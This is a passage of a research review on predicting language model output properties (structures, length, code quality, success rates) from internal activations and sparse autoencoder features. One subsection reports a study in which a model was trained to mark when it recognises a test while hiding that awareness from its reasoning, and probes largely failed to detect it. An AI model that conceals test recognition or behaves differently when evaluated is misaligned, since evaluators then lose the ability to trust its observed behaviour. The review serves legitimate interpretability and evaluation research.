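|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 5 | 0.743 | 0.972 | 0.633 | 0.978 | 0.790 |
| Exception, few-shot | 5 | 0.744 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
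| Comment | 8 | 0.743 | 0.687 | 0.887 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Comment, few-shot | 4 | 0.740 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Print | 5 | 0.740 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Print, few-shot | 4 | 0.725 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.957 |
| All six sets (average) | 31 | 0.740 | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.900 |

SPA did better than the ten generated answers in 22 of the 24 comparisons and took about a fifth of the time. It did not do better for exception instructions at layer 9 (0.633) or comment instructions at layer 1 (0.687).

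Lee and colleagues conclude that layers about two-thirds of the way through the network work best. The evidence for this is thin, because the four averages are within 0.03 of each other and layer 16 has the highest correlation in only three of the six sets. Layer 1, where the model has barely processed the prompt, averages 0.911, which suggests that the wording alone may explain much of the correlation.

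SPA performs well for a tool that needs no training data. Matching its correlation of 0.918 by sampling would take about 44 generated answers per prompt, if the sampling error follows the noise formula of the previous section. That formula gives a correlation of √(1/(1 + c/m)) for m answers, and the correlation of 0.740 with ten answers implies c = 8.3.

However, the estimate depends on the baseline's correlations being correct, and they are strangely uniform. They all lie between 0.725 and 0.744, even though the six sets differ in their structures, the number of prompts, and presumably the spread of the true tallies. By a rough calculation, chance alone should produce differences of about 0.1 between averages like these. The paper does not comment on the uniformity.

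### What four to eight prompts can show

Each correlation in the table compares a handful of prompts, so it could easily have come out differently with another handful. Fisher's transformation gives a rough 95% interval for a correlation r from n points. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.918 and five prompts, z is 1.576 and its standard error is 0.707. Going 1.96 standard errors each way gives values of z from 0.190 to 2.962, and these convert back to correlations of 0.19 and 0.99.

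| Correlation | Prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.918 (SPA's average at layer 16) | 5 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| 0.740 (average for ten generated answers) | 5 | −0.41 to 0.98 |
| 0.994 (print, layer 16) | 5 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| 0.751 (comment, layer 16) | 8 | 0.10 to 0.95 |
| 0.923 (print few-shot, layer 16) | 4 | −0.34 to 1.00 |

The first two rows treat an average over six sets as if it came from a single set of five prompts. Making five forecasts for each set doesn't narrow these intervals much, because the instructions stay the same and averaging only reduces the variation from the choice of programming problems.

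The six sets together are stronger evidence than any one of them. If they all had the same underlying correlation and the prompts were independent draws, combining the sets would give a correlation of 0.94 for SPA at layer 16 (interval 0.82 to 0.98) and 0.74 for the ten generated answers (interval 0.39 to 0.90). Neither assumption is quite right, since Lee and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand and many are close variants. SPA's advantage on these prompts is still probably real, but its size is uncertain.

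That advantage may not help the developer. One of the five options in the exception set is to give no instruction. Gemma presumably writes few handlers in that case, and SPA presumably gives it a very low score because nothing in the prompt mentions exceptions. This one point could produce a high correlation by itself, as in the following invented example.

| Instruction | True frequency | Score P |
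|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| hesitant request | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| short order | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| longer order | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| heartfelt plea | 0.75 | 3.0 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.96, even though the four real requests are in exactly the wrong order. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0. A developer who trusted the ranking would pick the hesitant request, the worst of the four. Lee and colleagues report only correlations, not per-instruction tallies, so readers can't tell how well SPA orders the real requests. It would be more useful to know how often SPA's top-ranked instruction was actually the best, and how much worse than the best it was when it wasn't.

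The comment instructions are a harder test because three of them ask for fewer comments. An instruction such as "Do not write comments" still mentions comments, so it could activate the same features as a request for them and raise P while lowering the true tally. SPA has no features that count against a structure, which may be why the comment instructions have the lowest correlation of the six sets at layers 1 and 16. But at layers 9 and 25 the correlations are 0.887 and 0.860, so the features at those layers may partly distinguish a request from a ban.

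The few-shot prompts are easier than they look, because the examples already contain the target structure. The developer could guess without a tool that four examples with exception handlers will produce more handlers than none. The formula for P also suits this case, because the fraction of active tokens jumps with the first example and then levels off. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens without examples, each example adds 60 tokens, and a feature for exceptions is active on 12 of those 60. With zero to four examples, the fraction is 0, 0.12, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17.

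The model's output frequencies could easily follow the same curve, because one example may be enough to show it which structure to produce. If the true frequencies were 0.05, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.82, their correlation with these fractions would be above 0.99. But a text search that counted the word "try" and divided by prompt length would also produce this kind of curve. The high correlations for the few-shot sets (0.908 to 0.959 across all layers) are therefore weak evidence that SPA has found anything inside the model.

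### What the chosen features respond to

SPA does not check what its features mean, so Lee and colleagues looked up some of them on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which an SAE's features are most active. For exceptions at layer 16, SPA selected feature 2423, which is active on the word "throw" in code that passes on an error. For print statements, it selected feature 4961, which is active on text like "System.out.println".

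Both of these come from languages other than Python. Java programs print with "System.out.println", and languages such as Java and JavaScript signal errors with "throw", where Python uses "raise". So the features seem to represent something more general than a particular spelling, which helps SPA because its positive prompt only describes the structure in English. But a throw statement signals an error and a try-except clause catches one, so feature 2423 is related to the target but doesn't represent the target itself.

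While studying try-except clauses, Lee and colleagues also found features for the idea of trying again, which would lead the model to suggest several solutions instead of one. They present this as a sign that the method could extend to more abstract behaviour. It also shows that the method can pick up features for something other than the target structure. "Try-except clause" contains the ordinary word "try", and a feature for repeated attempts would add to P despite having little to do with exception handling.

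Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, compared the features their method selected with random ones, a check that SPA lacks. Their method also uses SAE features of the prompt, but to choose worked examples for few-shot prompts. On four text classification tasks with Gemma 2, average accuracy was 73.46% with the selected features and 72.14% with random ones. Using SAE features at all therefore accounted for most of the performance, and selecting the right ones added 1.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues did not test whether five random features that respond to code would rank the instructions nearly as well as SPA's five. If they would, SPA's selection step contributes less than it seems to.

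Lee and colleagues also used the chat version of Gemma 2 with SAEs for the base version, which is the model before it was trained to follow instructions. This mismatch may not matter much. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) selected features on the base version of the same model and found that some of them kept their effect in the chat version.

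### From syntax to correct code

Lee and colleagues name two main limits of their work. The first is that counting syntactic structures is a fairly artificial goal, since developers care more about whether the code works.

Tahimic and Cheng looked for SAE features that predict this, again with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and MBPP. They had the base model attempt each problem once at temperature 0 and marked a solution correct if it passed all three tests. On half of the problems, they searched all 26 layers for features whose activation at the last prompt token differed most between problems the model solved and problems it failed. Unlike SPA, their method needed the results of real runs to choose features.

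The best features were weak predictors. Both the one associated with correct code and the one associated with wrong code had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless describe error detection as reliable, because the feature for wrong code has an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of wrong programs that the feature flagged, 98.5%, with the share of flagged programs that were wrong, 70.3%. However, flagging every program would give about the same score, 0.82, if about 70% of them were wrong. The feature for correct code was active on formatting tokens, and only 36.2% of the programs it picked out were correct.

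SPA's high correlations for try-except clauses are not evidence that a similar count would predict correctness. An instruction can ask for an exception handler by name, so that the feature for exceptions is active on the prompt itself, but it doesn't contain the solution to the problem.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of SPA as of December 2026, but at least two later methods use SAE features to choose prompts that lead to correct answers. The first, PULSE by Hao and colleagues, averages each feature's activation over all the tokens of a prompt, much as SPA does, but keeps the activation strengths. It then learns from labelled data which features are associated with good examples. For each of 64 training questions, Hao and colleagues drew 32 candidate sets of examples and measured how much each set raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. They then compared every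 pair of sets for the same question, which gave 31,744 pairs. A feature scores highly if the set in which it is more active tends to be the more helpful of the pair.

To rank the sets for a new question, PULSE computes

score = Σ w × (average activation with the examples − average activation without them),

where w is the weight of a feature. With Gemma 2, it uses the 512 features with the highest scores and the 512 with the lowest. The weights can be negative, so a feature can count against a prompt, which SPA doesn't allow. The subtraction removes whatever the question would have activated anyway.

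With four examples per prompt, the sets that PULSE ranked first gave an average accuracy of 76.3% on the four classification tasks, compared with 73.0% for sets chosen for having similar SAE features to the question and 69.9% for random sets. Hao and colleagues also tested whether features carry over between tasks, using a version of the method that picks examples one at a time from a large pool. Features learned on one task and used on another gave an average accuracy of 76.05%, compared with 77.34% for features learned on the task itself. This suggests that some of what PULSE learns applies beyond a single benchmark. But PULSE lacks SPA's main advantage, because it needs questions with known answers and over two thousand evaluations before it can rank example sets.

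Cho, Kwon and Hockenmaier (2025), in *On the Versatility of Sparse Autoencoders for In-Context Learning*, select prompts without training by using the SAE's error instead of its features. They pass each candidate prompt through the model up to a chosen layer, take the activation at the last token, and measure how far the SAE's approximation is from the original. They then choose the prompt with the largest error. Their hypothesis, which they don't establish, is that an activation containing more knowledge is harder to break down into a few features.

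On restaurant reviews, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and fifteen randomly drawn sets of examples, choosing the set with the largest error scored 83.8 (the average of accuracy and F1) at layer 28. Without selection, the sets averaged 80.7, and choosing the set with the smallest error scored 78.3. The choice of layer matters, since at layer 21 the largest error gave 80.7 and the smallest gave 81.2. On multiple-choice science questions, the rule raised the score from 63.9 to 65.2.

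Cho and colleagues' method can't be set to look for a particular structure, so it can't help a developer who wants exception handlers. SPA accepts any structure the developer can describe. Of the three methods, only SPA targets a chosen property of the answer without learning from earlier results.

### Which models have public SAEs

Lee and colleagues also name access as a limit. SPA needs the model's activations, so the developer must be able to download the model's weights, and it needs an SAE trained on that model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide neither weights nor SAEs for GPT and Claude.

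Lee and colleagues suggest getting around this by analysing a prompt on an open model and applying the ranking to a closed one. They report that early experiments between Gemma-2b and Gemma-2-2b "have shown promise", but give no figures. These are small models from two generations by the same company, so success there would not show that a ranking from Gemma also holds for a far larger model from another developer. For instance, a large model might add an exception handler whenever asked, which would leave nothing to rank.

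For open models, SAEs are much easier to find now than when Lee and colleagues did their experiments. The Gemma 2 SAEs they used are still available from Google, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) added SAEs for every size of Gemma 3. The Qwen team released SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and He and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3. For Llama, researchers have used the Llama Scope SAEs and a set from the company Goodfire. *AuditBench* (2026) used the Goodfire SAEs to look for hidden behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model.

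| Model | Layers with SAEs | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | all | mainly base |
| Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | all | base and chat |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 8B, 30B) | all | base |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B) | all | chat |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0 to 8 | chat |
| Qwen3.5 (2B, 9B, 35B) | all | base |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | all | chat |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | all | base |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 50 | chat |

Neuronpedia hosts many SAEs and descriptions of their features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used SAEs from Neuronpedia for six models, including GPT-2 Small and a DeepSeek-R1 model.

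Individual users have also begun to train their own SAEs. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, with 40,960 features per layer. Its maker trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of coding text, so more of its features may concern programming than in a general SAE. The suite could therefore suit SPA's task better, but nobody appears to have tried using them together.

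Someone repeating the experiment today would probably choose Gemma 3. Its SAEs include versions for the chat models, which removes the mismatch in the original test, and its largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the one Lee and colleagues used. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the Google DeepMind team that made the SAEs, recommends those with about 262,000 features for finding features connected to a behaviour. That is sixteen times as many as the SAEs in the original test had, so a concept that one feature covered there might be spread over several, and keeping only the top five could miss some of them.

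The Qwen team left out extremely large activations when training its SAEs because they made training unstable. These activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text, so the SAEs for these models may describe that token poorly. Since SPA counts every token of the prompt, it would be sensible to leave out the first one when using these models.

The supply of SAEs also depends on a few organisations because training them is expensive. Google DeepMind's team stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce the Gemma 3 set, and says in the same post that it now gives lower priority to basic research on tools like SAEs.

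## Predictors trained on past runs: form, code quality and success rate

SPA needs no training data, but it works best for structures mentioned in the prompt, and its scores are not frequencies. A developer who can run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can instead train a predictor on those runs. The predictor learns which activation patterns tend to precede answers with the target property, so it can predict properties that the prompt doesn't mention, such as whether a solution will be correct.

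### The training recipe

Lugoloobi and colleagues set out the procedure most fully, for forecasts of success on maths and coding problems:

1. Run the model K times on each training prompt and record the share of correct answers.
2. Pass each prompt through the model once and save the activations at every layer, for the last few positions of the prompt.
3. For each layer and position, fit a linear probe that predicts the recorded share.
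4. Keep the probe that does best on the validation prompts and score it once on the test prompts.

They fit the probes by ridge regression. If hᵢ is the activation for prompt i and sᵢ is its observed success rate, ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise

Σ (sᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + α‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the probe from memorising its labels, including their sampling errors. Memorisation is a real danger because one of their collections has only 640 training problems. They try eight values of α between 0.001 and 10,000. A model with 28 layers and five candidate positions would give 28 × 5 × 8 = 1,120 probes to choose from.

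For yes-or-no labels, some researchers use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the model's internal features, w·h, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)). Others use a small neural network, which can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses but also fits noise more easily.

An even simpler method needs no fitting. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations of the questions that the model answered correctly, do the same for those it got wrong, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction w, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction:

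score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. This takes little data. With 160 trivia questions the direction already worked well, and with 2,560 it did as well as with 48,540.

Most of the work is in producing the labels. Fifty runs on each of 6,000 training problems would require the model to generate 300,000 answers. But a single run per prompt can be enough for training, because squared error is lowest on average when the predictor outputs the true frequency, even if each label is only 0 or 1. The errors in individual labels tend to cancel across prompts.

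A probe trained on past runs can learn how often a model produces a structure only if those runs are sampled at the temperature the developer will use. At temperature zero, the label records whether a single answer has the property, so the probe learns to predict that instead of a frequency. Most of the studies below use one answer per prompt, often generated at temperature zero. They test whether activations predict an answer's properties, and only a few compare the prediction with a measured frequency.

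### Answer length

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of an answer. Two of these, the answer's length and the number of steps in a maths solution, concern its form. The others are which animal will appear in a story, which option the model will choose after a short explanation, whether that choice will be correct, and whether the model will correctly agree or disagree with a factual statement. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base version of each, generating one answer per prompt at temperature zero.

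The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and more weakly for the base models. Forecasts of the other four properties were better than chance. All six forecasts kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, for example when the predictor had trained on grade-school maths and was tested on competition problems.

Length and step count were easiest to read in the middle layers, the animal and the chosen option were easiest to read in the late layers, and correctness was about equally readable everywhere after the first few. A developer with a new target therefore has to search the layers again. Asking the model doesn't work as a substitute for a trained predictor. When Dong, Zhou and colleagues told the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the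 real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better.

Their tests were easier than a real forecast. They threw out stories with no animal or with several, kept only each model's four most frequent animals, and balanced the classes. A developer would have to forecast for the discarded stories too. They also added partly written answers to the data, each cut off a few tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared. By then a story might have mentioned wings or a nest, so some of the accuracy may come from text the model had already written.

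Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) give clearer results on length in *How Much is Left?*. They trained linear probes at the last prompt position for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using one answer per prompt at temperature 0.7. They joined the activations of all layers into one vector, so they didn't have to choose a layer. For comparison they used the best constant guess, the median length of the test answers. The table gives the average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

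| Prompts | Constant guess | Probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 |
| Long reasoning (OpenThoughts) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 |

When the prompt fixed the length, as in counting down, the probe was nearly exact. On ordinary questions, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the constant guess across the three models. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, the ratio was 0.71 on grade-school maths, about the same as for Llama.

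Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because length varies from run to run. To measure this variation, Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each grade-school test problem. On average, an answer's length was 34.8 tokens away from the median of the other nine, which is roughly the best that any forecast from the prompt could achieve. The probe reduced the error from 58.7 tokens, for a constant guess, to 42.3, which is 69% of the way to that limit.

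These figures leave out every answer that reached the 1,024-token limit. For Llama, that was 16% of test answers on competition maths and 31% on OpenThoughts. A developer can't know in advance which prompts will lead to answers that long, and very long answers are often the ones worth predicting.

*Length Value Model* (2026) uses a model trained to estimate, at every token, how much of the answer remains. It compares each forecast with 64 sampled answers, so its target is much less noisy. On 8,192 new maths problems, the relative error at the end of the prompt averaged 26.9%, compared with 32.6% for an earlier method from *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), which forecasts length from the language model's own activations.

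### Format instructions and required content

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a model would follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups of ten closely related prompts. They trained a logistic probe on 200 prompts that the model had followed and 200 that it had not, then tested it on 600 of each.

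The probe's AUROC was 0.757 for Qwen3-8B and 0.759 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it ranked a prompt the model followed above one it didn't about three times in four. The model's stated confidence was little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.518. Dong, Zhang and colleagues describe the probes as "far from being a reliable predictor". The probes' scores are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same 1,200 prompts.

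Compliance may be hard to forecast because tiny changes to a prompt can reverse the outcome. In a pilot experiment, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many test cases fail. The models answered at temperature zero, which can exaggerate such differences. A prompt that the model would follow in 52% of sampled runs could count as a success, and a slightly different prompt that it would follow in 48% could count as a failure. A probe trained on frequencies wouldn't have to separate the two prompts.

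*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) includes a forecast closer to the question about exception handlers, because it predicts whether something specific will appear in the answer. The probes predict whether a model's answer about a dish will avoid each of five ingredients. After training on 900 dishes, the best probe was right 83.8% of the time on 100 new ones, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient. The probe therefore made a little over a quarter fewer errors. At layer 8 of 32, the probes did no better than this baseline.

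### Code quality

Wakamatsu and colleagues built a predictor called PreMaQ that forecasts two scores for the code a model is about to write. The Code Smell Score depends on the complaints of Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style:

10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other complaints) / statements,

with a minimum of 0. A function of ten statements with two style complaints scores 8, and one with a single error scores 5.

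The Maintainability Index runs from 0 to 100 and summarises how easy the code should be to maintain:

100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) / 171.

L is the number of lines, C measures how much the code branches, and V measures its size in operators and operands. Ten lines with V = 100 and C = 3 score about 64. Doubling both L and V lowers the score to 55, while raising C by ten instead lowers it by only 1.3. Predicting this index therefore largely means predicting the code's length. The work on answer length shows that activations carry information about length.

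Four models, from 6.7 to 27 billion parameters, wrote one program for each of 2,695 tasks from four benchmarks. A small neural network used the activations at the last prompt position in all layers to predict each program's scores for code smells, maintainability and correctness (the share of tests it passed). When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, the average Spearman correlation was 0.57 for code smells and 0.65 for maintainability, but only 0.32 for correctness.

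Correctness may be harder to forecast because it depends on details the model works out while writing. But it also varies less on the easier benchmarks. On HumanEval+, for example, the four models passed between 83% and 97% of the tests on average, which leaves few failures to predict. Wakamatsu and colleagues had only one program per task, so they can't separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs, and we don't know how high any of these correlations could have been.

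The forecasts were less reliable on a benchmark that was not in the predictor's training data. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the four models.

| Test benchmark | Code smells, same benchmark | Code smells, unseen | Maintainability, same benchmark | Maintainability, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164 tasks) | 0.37 to 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 0.62 to 0.73 |
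| MBPP+ (378) | 0.43 to 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| BigCodeBench (1,098) | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.51 |
| LiveCodeBench (1,055) | 0.50 to 0.81 | −0.18 to 0.47 | 0.67 to 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.69 |
| Average, weighted by tasks | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The maintainability forecasts improved on HumanEval+, probably because the other three benchmarks supplied far more training tasks. On the two large benchmarks, most of the code-smell forecasts failed. For Qwen3.5-27B on LiveCodeBench, the correlation was −0.18, so code with a higher forecast tended to be slightly worse. For DeepSeek-Coder on the same benchmark, the maintainability correlation was −0.07 and the average error rose from 5.7 points to 41.7.

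Wakamatsu and colleagues conclude that the predictor generalises, since 15 of the 16 correlations for each score were positive and statistically significant. This is a weak test, because with over a thousand tasks even a correlation of 0.08 can be significant, and one that small is almost useless to a developer. Maintainability forecasts seem to generalise between benchmarks in most cases, but forecasts of code smells need training tasks similar to the ones the developer cares about.

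### Success rate

Lugoloobi and colleagues come closest to forecasting a true output frequency, because they ran each model several times per problem. On problems from the AMC school competition, their linear probes' predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rates of Qwen2.5-Math, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 0.58 with those of GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning effort.

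The GPT-OSS success rates are noisier than the Qwen rates because they come from five runs per problem rather than 50, so Qwen's higher score doesn't mean that its success is easier to forecast. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both models, the noise limits from the second section would be 0.98 for Qwen and 0.85 for GPT-OSS. Dividing each model's score by its limit gives about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.68 for GPT-OSS.

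The same activations predict how hard a problem is for people better than they predict the model's own success rate. The AMC collection gives each problem a difficulty score based on the results of students who sat the competition, and probes for this score reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. For Qwen, noise in the success rates is too small to explain the gap between 0.64 for success rate and 0.85 or more for human difficulty. The Qwen models' activations seem to carry a clearer signal of how hard a problem is in general than of whether the model will solve it.

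A yes-or-no forecast is enough for some uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained logistic probes to predict whether a model would succeed at temperature zero, or whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right. They averaged the AUROC over three maths collections.

| Model | Temperature zero | Most common of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
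| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.85 |

They suggest that success at temperature zero is generally easier to predict because the outcome has no sampling noise, but only one of the three models clearly fits this pattern. On LiveCodeBench, the target was whether at least one of five programs was correct. The AUROC was about 0.9 for two Qwen coding models that solved roughly 15% of the problems.

### The effect of longer reasoning

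Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much they write. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to forecast. This is plausible because the model can find and correct mistakes as it reasons, in ways that the prefill computation doesn't determine.

| Reasoning effort | AMC, correlation with success rate | Three maths collections, AUROC | Same, with a small neural network | LiveCodeBench, AUROC |
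|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The AMC column declines most steadily. But the model also solved more problems at higher effort, which can lower the noise limit because five runs are too few to distinguish success rates near 100%.

The attainable correlation also falls in the opposite case, where the model always solves some problems and always fails the others. There is then no sampling noise, but the observed rates contain only two values, and a probe that gives every problem a different forecast can't match all those ties. If the model solves a share t of the problems, the highest Spearman correlation for such a probe is

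√(3t(1 − t)),

which is 0.85 at t = 0.60 and 0.63 at t = 0.84. If the model's accuracy rose by that much, a probe that came equally close to the maximum at both settings would fall from 0.58 to about 0.43, and that would account for most of the drop to 0.40. The real success rates probably lie between these two cases, and more runs per problem would show how much of the decline remains.

The fall in the second column, from 0.78 to 0.64, is even less secure. One of the three maths collections, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model solved 28 of them at high effort. The AUROC for AIME 2025 therefore depends on where the probe ranks two failures. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change that AUROC by 0.5 and the three-way average by about 0.17, which is more than the whole fall.

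Small neural networks appear to recover the signal at high effort in the third column, with an AUROC of 0.76. But they predicted the AMC success rates much worse than linear probes did, and their score fell from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort. They were trained on 640 problems with five runs each, so they may have fitted noise.

On LiveCodeBench, neither the model's success rate (77%, 77% and 79%) nor the probes' AUROC changed much with effort. This is consistent with the declines in maths coming mainly from higher accuracy. It could also mean that extra reasoning did little for these coding problems.

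Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, at higher effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrote increasingly long reasoning on problems that people find hard, even those it could solve reliably. So the length of its reasoning is a poor sign that it will fail.

The effect may also depend on what the probe predicts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to call an external tool. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high effort, the decision was strongly predictable before the model wrote anything, less predictable early in the reasoning, and more predictable again towards the end. The prompt may make it fairly clear whether a request needs a tool, whereas the success of a long calculation depends on many later steps.

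### Knowledge questions and mathematics

A probe trained on one subject would save developers a lot of labelling if it also worked on others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found the correctness direction from trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

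| Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trivia (the training subject) | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The direction also worked on other factual questions, in several cases better than on trivia. It seems to measure something like familiarity. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's scored highest. Some models occasionally replied that they didn't know, and those questions scored even lower than the ones the models got wrong.

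The direction was nearly useless on word problems, and no better than chance for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and mathematical correctness differently. But simple arithmetic gave some of the best results, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps.

Accuracy on the word problems was also low, between 10.7% and 44.3%. The models probably answered without writing out their working, which is an unusual way to use them. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on maths problems, and those probes did predict success in maths. The activations therefore carry a usable signal for maths, but training on trivia questions doesn't reveal it. A developer who wants to forecast maths results needs labelled maths problems to train on.

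### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Safety evaluators want to forecast how often a model will treat a prompt as a test, because models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. Counting remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation" misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The task is then to predict whether § will appear.

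None of their methods worked reliably. The best of ten linear probes, reading the position just before the reasoning begins, had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. It scored 0.850 and 0.794 on two of them, but 0.527 and 0.512 on the other two, where it was indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.850 is also suspect, because every prompt on that benchmark begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

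Two other techniques gave similar results. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, had a median of 0.717. An Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632.

These scores are weaker evidence about the training recipe than they appear, because Donnelly and colleagues built every predictor on the original model, before it had learned to use the symbol, and none of the predictors ever saw an example of it. They chose this setup because an evaluator who suspects that a model hides its awareness has no labels either. A probe trained on past appearances of the symbol might do much better, but it would need labels that such an evaluator lacks.

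### Reading part of the answer

A forecast made at the end of the prompt can't account for what happens once sampling begins. In one example from *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with a request in 70% of runs when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". The right forecast at the end of the prompt is the average over all such openings, so it can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about the run in progress.

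They studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing requests and siding with a user who is in the wrong. With ten runs per prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts gave mixed outcomes, depending on the model and the behaviour. They then cut the answers off after each sentence, generated ten continuations from each point, and trained linear probes to predict the share of continuations that showed the behaviour.

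The probes put the frequency on the correct side of one half in 64% to 91% of cases. Their average error was typically 0.1 to 0.2 for free-form answers and 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions. Part of this error comes from the labels, which are frequencies estimated from ten continuations. When the true frequency is one half, such an estimate is off by 0.12 on average, so some of the free-form forecasts may be about as accurate as this test can measure.

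Length predictions also improve when a probe reads each new token of the answer. Merzouk and colleagues compared this method with counting down from the forecast made at the end of the prompt. For Llama on grade-school maths, the average error in the number of tokens left was 36.6 with the new readings and 44.0 with the countdown. Across all models and datasets, the new readings improved the estimate by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases.

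*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses a separate model that reads one finished answer and the reasoning behind it, then forecasts how often new runs would give the same answer. This method needs a complete run first, so the fair comparison is with generating a few more runs and counting how often that answer appears.

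## Forecasting the whole spread of answers

A probe trained on past runs forecasts one property. A developer who has a probe for exception handlers and also wants to forecast comments must label the runs again and train another probe. Separate forecasts also don't show how often properties occur together. If 26% of answers will have an exception handler and 35% will have comments, the share with both could be anything from zero to 26%.

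Another approach is to forecast the activations the model will compute while it writes its answer. Those activations depend on the whole answer, so the developer can apply many probes to the same forecast.

### One forecast, several probes

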